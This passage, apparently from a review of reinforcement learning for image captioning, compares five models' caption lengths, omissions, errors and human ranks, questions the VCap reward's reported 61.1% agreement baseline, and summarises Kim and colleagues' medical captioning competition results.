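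Lu and colleagues' human evaluation is the most extensive. An AI judge compared five models' captions for 500 images and listed possible omissions and errors, and annotators then checked each one and ranked the captions:

| Model | Average length in words | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCap, second round | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 | 2.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 | 2.81 |
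| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 4,289 | 442 | 2.85 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 | 3.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 | 3.58 |

VCap's model has only 8 billion parameters, so its first place and its few errors in such long captions are impressive. But Seed 2.0 Pro omitted almost as little and made fewer errors in captions a third as long. The annotators ranked the captions on accuracy, completeness and detail, none of which penalizes length. They also ignored subjective remarks, such as "an intimate and slightly voyeuristic perspective" in one VCap caption of a street, which *BalCapRL*'s pointability test would penalize.

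The VCap reward agreed with the human ranking on 61.1% of caption pairs. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but they counted ties as agreement, so the true baseline may be higher. Training on the reward still improved the model, probably because training averages out many of the judge's random errors.

Kim and colleagues submitted their captions to a medical captioning competition, whose organisers scored them automatically on hidden test images. After reinforcement learning, the overall score rose by an average of 3.4% and the factuality score by 5.8% for three models on two tracks. Factuality remained low on the standard track, where one model's score rose from 0.184 to 0.193 out of 1. The factuality score also compares the caption with a reference text, and the researchers caution that they did not independently verify whether the captions are clinically correct for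 the image.
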